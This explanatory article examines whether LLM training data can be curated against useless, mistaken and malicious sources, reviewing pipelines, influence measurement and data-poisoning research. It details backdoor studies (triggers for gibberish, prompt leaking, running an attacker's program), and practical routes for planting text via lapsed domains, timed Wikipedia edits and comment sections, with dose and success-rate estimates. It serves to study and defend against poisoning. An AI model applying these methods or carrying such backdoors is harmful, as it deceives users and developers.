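# Can training data be curated to remove the influence of malicious, incompetent or useless sources?

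## What would it mean to remove a source's influence?

Training data curation means deciding which documents a machine-learning model learns from, which ones developers label or rewrite, and how much weight each one gets. It matters a great deal for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from trillions of words that nobody has read in full. Some of those words come from people who want to mislead, some from people who are wrong, and a large part from pages with nothing worth learning. Developers want to remove the influence of these sources while keeping what the model learns from the rest. How far they can do so depends partly on what "influence" means, and people use the word in several ways.

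### Learning one token at a time

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a little more probability, whether or not the passage is true. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. It is zero if that probability was one and large if it was close to zero.

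Every token therefore works as a label for the text before it. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models draws a practical conclusion from this in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its account of six fully open models. A document that contains "2+2=5" has one wrong label, but the tokens around the 5 are still good labels. The team therefore trained on machine-written maths solutions without checking the answers, and removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as text stuck in a loop. The policy is debatable, since the one wrong token is sometimes the one that matters most, but the observation is useful because most bad documents are bad only in places.

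Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gives a model most of its knowledge. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continues this training on more carefully chosen text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for this model. After these two stages it is still a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, ratings, and tasks whose outcome a program or another model can score.

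A bad source can enter at any stage of training, and a document makes up a larger share of the data in a smaller stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion. The same page would therefore make up a share of the midtraining data up to 59 times as large as its share of the pretraining data.

### One page's route into a training set

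Outsiders learn how training data is prepared mostly from a few projects that publish everything. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the documentation of 27 models whose developers had released the finished model but not the full recipe. The developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of the models, but explained how they had acquired the data for only five. The steps below are therefore typical of the open projects, and closed developers may well do things differently.

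Suppose a hobbyist posts a bicycle maintenance page that tells readers to oil their brake pads, which is bad advice because oiled pads don't grip. Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web for public use, may well collect the page. Its October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 of Common Crawl's archives, which held 252.6 billion documents, including several copies of many pages.

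The first step is to extract the text from each web page's code, leaving out menus and buttons. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that a better extraction tool alone raised a model's average score on 22 benchmark tasks by at least 2.5 points. The next step is to filter the pages with simple rules. The Olmo 3 pipeline drops pages that come from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols, repeat themselves, or contain common spam phrases. A small program then guesses each page's language and discards pages that are not in English.

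The pipeline then removes duplicates in three passes. One removes exact copies. Another finds near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, and keeps the most recently crawled version, so a slightly altered copy can displace an older original. The last pass cuts long passages that recur across documents.

| Point in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Start | 252.6 billion |
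| After the rules and the language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

The brake page passes all of these steps because it is in English, is the hobbyist's own work, and contains no spam. The next step is the quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that developers can drop those with low scores.

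Li and colleagues measured a web page's "quality" by how closely it resembled examples of the text they wanted, and kept the top 10% of pages. They trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were the desired examples, which were answers written for training assistants and popular posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. They chose these examples because the resulting models did best on benchmarks. Using Wikipedia articles instead lowered the average benchmark score from 41.0 to 35.7. Human judgments of quality were of limited help. An earlier paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a similar classifier that learned to tell Wikipedia, books and selected web pages from raw Common Crawl. These classifiers don't check whether claims are true, so a friendly, clear explanation of how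 to oil brake pads should score about as well as a friendly, clear warning against it.

The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, then trained many tiny models on different blends to predict which blend would work best. They dropped the lowest grades and repeated the highest up to seven times. A bad page with a good score can therefore get more weight than it had on the web. The K2 Team scored pages with three quality classifiers and used the highest score, so a page can reach the top tier by scoring well on only one of them.

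Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, survives standard filters. Applied separately, the English filter left 28.2% of the tokens, a repetition filter left 45.3%, and a rule that a page must contain at least two common words such as "the" or "of" left 50.4%. The whole set of rules, modelled on the RefinedWeb dataset, left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, the full procedure of Li and colleagues, which also removes duplicates and applies the quality classifier, left 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens.

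### Useless, incompetent and malicious sources

Developers built most data curation tools to remove useless text. Useless sources, such as keyword lists, broken menus and slightly reordered copies of the same product blurb, contain little that helps a model predict anything people care about. Whether such text does harm or only wastes computing time is in dispute.

An incompetent source is wrong without meaning to be, like the hobbyist who believes in the oil. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a corpus with many copies of the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They explain that junk, such as random strings of letters, has a different effect. It changes the range of texts a model has to deal with, but a large enough model can learn that gibberish follows gibberish without changing what it predicts after "The capital of France is". The false sentence supplies a wrong label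 that competes with the right one for that prediction, and if the corpus repeats it often enough, a bigger model will only learn it more reliably.

A malicious source publishes text to influence the model. This is called poisoning, and its best-known result is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase, the trigger, is present. Poisoned text can be accurate, well written and ordinary-looking. Malicious sources also differ from other bad sources because they can adapt. An attacker who learns of a filtering rule will write text that passes it, while spam-like pages fail the same rules year after year because nobody wrote them with the rules in mind.

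The same page can fall under either of the last two headings. Someone who sincerely believes bad advice about brakes and someone paid to spread it may post identical text, and a model that trains on it will learn the same thing from both. They differ only once the developer improves the filter and the paid author rewrites the page to get past it.

There is some evidence on how common plain errors are. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that shared rare keywords with exam questions, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. These results are encouraging, but the study was very brief, and exam subjects are probably not where the web is least accurate.

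### Influence as a comparison

What has the brake page done to the model? The only clean way to put the question is to compare two models. Call the whole training set D, the documents from the suspect source S, and some measurable behaviour b, for instance how often the model recommends oil when someone asks about squeaking brakes. Then:

influence of S on b = E[b(model trained on D)] − E[b(model trained on D without S)]

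The E stands for expected value, the average over many training runs. We need an average because training starts from random numbers and takes documents in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. If models trained with S recommend oil in 8% of answers on average, and models trained without S do so in 3%, the influence of S on that behaviour is five percentage points.

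Zhang and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), defined the same quantity for single training examples. They trained many models on different subsets of a corpus and compared those that had seen a given example with those that had not. Most examples had almost no influence on any particular test passage, since models learn patterns that many documents share. The exceptions were examples with rare information. This is reassuring about one more mediocre page on brakes, but less so about poisoned documents, because an attacker can make their information rare by choosing a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else.

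One awkward consequence of the definition concerns copies. If twenty sites carry the same advice, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so each has an influence of about zero, even though the twenty together may have a lot. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) points out that near-duplicates can shrink the measured effect of the document they copy. S therefore has to be the whole group, and to find the group a developer needs provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, who made it and what was done to it.

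Another problem is that if the deleted source made up a tenth of the corpus, the second model may be worse simply because it trained for less time. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) therefore has both models train for the same number of steps, with other data filling the gap. This makes the comparison fairer, but the answer then depends on what the other data are.

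Measuring one suspect source's influence exactly is also expensive, because it would take at least one more full training run, and several for a decent average. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or $2.75 million. Researchers therefore measure influence directly on small models and estimate it for large ones.

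### Absent, unchanged, ignorant

"Removing a source's influence" may refer to any of three aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

The simplest aim is to remove the document from the dataset. Anyone who holds the dataset can check that it is gone, but its absence guarantees little about the model. The same advice may appear on another site or in synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon training data are synthetic, and models from other developers wrote a large part of them. A source that influenced those models could therefore influence the new one, even if none of the source's original pages are in the dataset.

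A developer may instead want the model to act as it would have acted without the source, which means an influence of about zero in the formula above. This does not require deletion, because a document can be in the training set and make no difference, as most do. Choosing b is difficult because testers can compare only the behaviours they think of testing, and a backdoor changes the model's answers only when the prompt contains the trigger.

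The most demanding aim is a model that lacks the content altogether. This requires removing every document that states the content, even those from good sources, along with documents from which a model could infer it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review evidence that filtering can substantially reduce what a model knows about biological weapons. They also cite work in which language models inferred general knowledge from facts scattered through their training data, and they warn that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

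The right aim depends on the source. For useless text, absence is enough, since the main point is to avoid wasting compute on it. Ignorance suits a recipe for a weapon, but it would usually be a mistake for ordinary errors, because an assistant that had never met the advice to oil brake pads could not warn anybody against it. For an incompetent source, a developer wants a model that knows of the mistake and does not repeat it. For a malicious source, the goal is unchanged behaviour, which is the hardest of the three to verify.

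### What a filter misses and what it throws away

Recall is the share of bad documents that a filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of good documents that it removes by mistake. Judging a filter requires both numbers. A program that discarded 97.9% of Common Crawl at random would have a recall of about 97.9% against any kind of poison, but its false-positive rate would be just as high because it can't tell bad documents from good ones.

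Even a good filter runs into trouble when the thing it looks for is rare. Take a billion documents, of which 1,000 are bad, and a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

- It removes 990 of the 1,000 bad documents and leaves 10.
- It also removes 1% of the other 999,999,000 documents, which is about 10 million good ones.

Only about one in ten thousand of the discarded documents was bad, so a person checking them by hand would read for weeks before finding a bad one.

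Wrongly discarding another 1% can matter even in a pipeline that already discards nearly everything, because mistakes of this sort cluster. A filter for bad advice about brakes will make most of its errors on good advice about brakes, and ten million documents could include much of what the web has on the subject. Casper and colleagues describe an example of this trade-off, a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model and removed many harmless documents along with the harmful ones.

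The recall figure is also doubtful. A random sample of a million documents from this corpus would contain, on average, one bad document, so nobody can measure recall by reading a random sample. Developers have to test the filter on bad documents they have already collected or written themselves. This works fairly well for useless text, because it changes little from year to year.

A malicious source, though, could get more than ten documents past the filter. Experiments have planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents. If the filter caught 99% of whatever an attacker wrote, the attacker would have to place 25,000 documents to get 250 through, which is laborious but possible for someone who can generate text by machine. It would be easier to find one style of document that passes and write 250 variations on it. The filter's recall on those documents would be close to zero, whatever it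 scored in testing.

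## How many malicious documents does it take to change a model?

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, the attack gets no harder as the training corpus grows. Earlier work on pretraining had expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which makes large models look safe. A tenth of a percent of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model would be about 15 billion tokens, which would be hard for anyone to write and get past the filters.

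### The same 250 at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using the available computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

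The backdoor was designed to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Producing gibberish does little harm in itself, but researchers can test for it on a base model at any point in training.

The team measured the attack's success by having the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so each token in a text with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, about as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely tokens. The team judged that a rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

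The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of malicious documents fell more than twentyfold, and the attack's success hardly changed. But model size and the amount of clean text grew together, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could be offsetting the dilution. The runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects because they vary the amount of clean text while model size stays the same. The attack worked about equally well in all of them, though they cover only a fourfold range.

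A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published intermediate versions, so the team could resume pretraining halfway through. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this directly.

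Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, success rates passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The team fitted a formula to these last results:

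success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches one. If we solve for β, n appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm, so a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The team acknowledges that other formulas might have fitted as well. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples in total, a sixteenfold higher rate cut the number needed from 90 to 20. A different training recipe could well give a number other than 250.

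### Why extra clean text may not help

Suppose k documents in the training data continue some phrase in a bad way and m documents continue it in a good way. If p is the probability that the model gives the bad continuation, the loss on these documents adds up to

−k log p − m log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = k/(k + m). The rest of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula at all. For the hobbyist's advice on brakes, m is the number of pages that warn against oil, and it rises as the developer adds more of the web. With 250 pages for oil and 250 against, p is a half. With 24,750 against, it is 1%. A good trigger, however, is a phrase that clean text almost never contains, so m is about zero and p is about one, whether the corpus holds ten billion tokens or ten trillion. Clean text can outweigh an honest mistake because some of it deals with the same question, but none of it deals with the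 trigger.

This is a simplified picture of a real model. Taken literally, it predicts that a single poisoned document would be enough, but 100 were too few. Each batch changes a real model only a little, and training on the text between poisoned documents adjusts the same internal numbers for other purposes, so the association probably has to recur often enough to last.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a more careful derivation for a toy case, a classifier that sorts points into two classes. It derives how strong a trigger must be (α) when the attacker controls a fraction π of one class. If the classifier can only weigh fixed inputs, α has to grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can form new internal features, it learns to detect the trigger, and α has to grow only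 as π^(−1/4), or about 3.2 times for the same reduction in poison. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², which is negligible when π is small. The share of poison still matters in this model, so the model explains only part of what Souly and colleagues saw, and a two-class classifier is much simpler than a language model.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training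 longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The proposed explanation is that the clean examples provide contrast. If every training example mentions Michael, the data doesn't show whether an oddity in the lists goes with the name or with the task. Clean lists for other people show that it goes with the name. This requires clean data of the same kind as the poison, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, so there is little reason to think that ordinary web text strengthens every backdoor. The result is more troubling for anyone who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it separately, since that test would have found nothing here.

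*SilentCall* (2026), another fine-tuning study, reports 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to an outside tool. A backdoor counted as working if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and success became common from about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues also found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. Without enough of them, the model also misbehaved when the trigger was absent, which made it easy to catch.

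### False claims without a trigger

A malicious source may want to change a model's answers without a trigger. Someone who spreads false medical advice, for example, wants it to reach every patient who asks, so the poisoned documents have to compete with correct text on the same subject.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in training data at a dose of 0.001%. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed the problem. The team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content,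 and about four in five of its alarms were right, but it does not change the poisoned model.

By the formula above, the effect in a case like this should depend on the poison's share of the text on one subject, which may be much larger than its share of the corpus. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical concepts appear in The Pile, a large open training set. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The same number of false documents would therefore make up a larger share of the text on an obscure drug than of the text on blood pressure. That is an inference from the counts, but it is why a tiny overall percentage is not very reassuring.

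In experiments that varied the amount of poison without a trigger, its effect increased gradually with the dose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred the one of two entities that the planted text favoured. For a base model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%.

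General damage to a model also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Their results roughly followed

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the runs. They prove that a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, so that halving the corruption would cut the damage to a quarter. Their models gave fractional exponents instead, which shifted with model size and training time. As a possible reason, they suggest that rare examples carry much of the useful signal. Whatever the right exponent, the damage shrinks as the corrupted share does, so adding good text helps. That is good news for incompetent and useless sources, which don't use triggers.

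The split between triggered and untriggered poison is a useful rule, but it probably doesn't always hold. At least one attack on fine-tuning data, in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), works differently and depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned.

### Which planted behaviours survive post-training

The main experiments of Souly and colleagues stopped at the base model, which few people ever use. An earlier study had gone further. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into assistants, first with example answers and then with pairs of better and worse answers. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

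- Writing gibberish after a trigger survived post-training, in some models on practically every prompt.
- Repeating the text of the prompt after a trigger also survived. An attacker could use this to steal private instructions, and models above a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- A bias towards one product, or towards a false statement such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, survived without any trigger.
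- Obeying harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive. The trigger often made the models incoherent instead, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have been too weak to learn anything so complicated.

The team also tried smaller doses of the gibberish attack, which still persisted at 0.001%, the dose that Alber and colleagues used for medical misinformation. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, this is a million tokens. The 420,000 tokens that sufficed for Souly and colleagues are of the same order of magnitude, so the two studies agree more closely than their percentages suggest.

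Further clean training weakens a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues trained Pythia with a backdoor that made it switch to German, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they poisoned only the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero. The simple formula with k and m doesn't predict any of this, presumably because clean text keeps changing internal numbers that the backdoor also relies on.

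Targeted correction worked much faster. The team trained poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions in German with answers in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But a developer can write such examples only if they know or guess what the attacker planted. There was no reason for ordinary post-training data to include examples that contradicted the gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' models, which may be why it survived.

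### Harder behaviours and larger models

In its summary, Anthropic restricts the 250-document finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiments made models much smaller than frontier models produce gibberish rather than steal data, and that they do not prove 250 documents could install a complex scheme in a frontier model.

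The best test of a harder behaviour so far supports this objection. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models run an attacker's program on the user's machine. With 250 of these documents, none of the five training runs produced a model that did so.

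With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or roughly half a million documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the command in 50.9% of single tries when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. Given 32 tries per prompt, it issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. Clean post-training barely reduced these rates, and capability tests on clean prompts did not reveal the backdoor.

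The results for doses in between are harder to interpret. With 2,500 documents containing the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, it did so on only 0.8%. The same 50,000 documents produced a rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had seen less clean text, and 0.6% in the smallest model, which had seen even less. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains this pattern. Each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs varied widely. At the 0.1% dose, three runs of the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger gave rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. The claim that only the number of poisoned documents matters is therefore much less secure for complicated behaviour than for gibberish.

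Triggered attacks seem to be easier on larger models. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text at the 0.1% dose, and the file-path trigger's success rate was 13.1% in the smallest, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In the propaganda study, however, untriggered preferences persisted less in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after post-training on example answers, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

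Nobody yet knows with confidence how this applies to the largest models. In a training set of 15.1 trillion tokens, the 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up about 0.000003%, a share nearly 60 times smaller than the smallest at which the attack worked for Souly and colleagues. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so their models see more clean text for their size than the models in these experiments did. The experiments also did not include midtraining, which might weaken a backdoor, as other clean training does, or give the poison more influence if it got into that smaller dataset too.

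## Can planted text get into a real training set?

The researchers who counted how many documents an attack needs put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get the text onto a web page, wait for a crawler to collect it, and hope that it survives the developer's processing. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could do this, and they found two ways to do it.

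### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Large image datasets often consist only of web addresses and captions, because copying and sharing the pictures would be expensive and legally risky. Users download the pictures from these addresses, sometimes years later. By then some domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images. The team then replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy and trained a model on it, and the model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought a few of the domains, returned only an error message, and logged the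 requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had tried to poison the datasets this way. In the dataset they could check most thoroughly, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The other route was through Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and any bad edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be included before editors undid them. From past edits, the team estimated that such an attacker could have got malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles, though bans and limits on editing would lower the figure in practice. Of the 35 other languages they studied, 22 were easier to poison than English,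 and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

The team warned everyone concerned. Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all, and the most popular download tool can check it. Three datasets that came out after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Checking hashes can also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Sites often resize and recompress their pictures, so if none of the changes was malicious, a strict check would wrongly reject about 62% of the pictures still online. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could correct it.

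Neither attack affects much of a modern text corpus. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so nobody can change them after the crawl, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the Olmo 3 models.

### From a comment box to the corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a July 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, deals with the rest of the web. Many ordinary sites let strangers write on them, and the team estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set:

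P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to the pages that got through the stage before. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran a standard extraction tool. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The Dolma 3 filters came next. Simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English filter 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what remained, which makes about 5.5% for the three together. So:

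0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to place 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor.

That figure counts pages drawn at random from the crawl, most of which have no comment section, so the attacker would actually post only a little over 6,000 comments. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so someone unwilling to register would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough. Souly and colleagues got their figure of 250 with documents more than thirty times as long as these comments, so 250 comments might well be too few.

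Because the chance of success is a product, a stage that becomes ten times stricter makes the whole attack ten times as laborious. Suppose a developer adds a filter that removes some share of the planted comments that now get through:

| Share the new filter removes | Chance of inclusion | Pages to try for 250 documents | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 0.07% | 370,000 | 13,000 |
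| 90% | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| 99% | 0.0013% | 19 million | 630,000 |

Graf and colleagues think an attacker could use automated posting to plant comments on between 100,000 and a million pages. If so, a filter would have to catch about nine in ten planted comments to make much difference.

Today's filters are far from able to catch planted comments, because they judge whole pages. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of the page. This also limits how much an attacker can gain by rewording a comment. When GPT-4.1 rewrote planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, the survival rate did not rise significantly. Even so, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300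 times the quality classifier's cut-off.

Advertisements don't work as a way to plant text in training data, even though anyone can buy space on other people's sites. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and the crawler doesn't run it. When the team ran the code on 10,000 pages, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text is not part of the page. The little text that appeared in the page itself came from the advertising system rather than from advertisers. The middle factor in the formula is therefore zero, so the other two don't matter.

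Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters, using a small OpenAI model to paraphrase them:

| What the planted text contained | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| An answer to a harmful request | 70.0% |
| The trigger phrase that went with the harmful answer | 6.7% |
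| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition of the prompt | 1.0% |

Rewriting training text removes most of what a triggered backdoor depends on but keeps about two thirds of the false or biased claims, so it protects better against backdoors than against plain propaganda.

### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The resulting preferences faded with post-training, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planting passages at the highest rate (0.1% of tokens) raised the preference for the favoured name by 19 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training. With a hundredth as much planted text, the preference rose by 11.2 points, of which 2.3 remained.

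The format mattered too. These passages were laid out as a labelled exchange between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Without labels, they read more like real comments and shifted the largest base model almost as much, by 18.2 points, but post-training removed the effect entirely. An attacker who drops the labels to avoid detection may therefore have less influence on the post-trained model.

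Even the smallest dose, 0.001%, is about 150 million tokens in a corpus of 15.1 trillion, or 3 million comments of this length. At the survival rates above, the attacker would have to post about 76 million comments for that many to get through. If 3.4% of pages accept comments, the October 2026 crawl has only about 73 million pages to post them on. Far fewer comments would probably be enough on an obscure subject.

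Graf and colleagues suggest several defences, none of which they tested. Developers could remove comments before filtering, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive crawls of the same page to find text that strangers have added. Site owners could require accounts, limit how often people post, and moderate more. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change there would reach most of them. However, removing comments would also remove useful ones. If someone has written under the hobbyist's page that oiled brake pads are dangerous, the most valuable text on the page would be lost.

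The estimate is rough. The team posted comments only on its own test sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam protection and moderators on real sites and is probably too high. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected and assumes that the crawler will return after the attacker has posted. The team tested only one filtering pipeline, and large AI companies may crawl and filter quite differently.

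### Artists' tools and Poison Fountain

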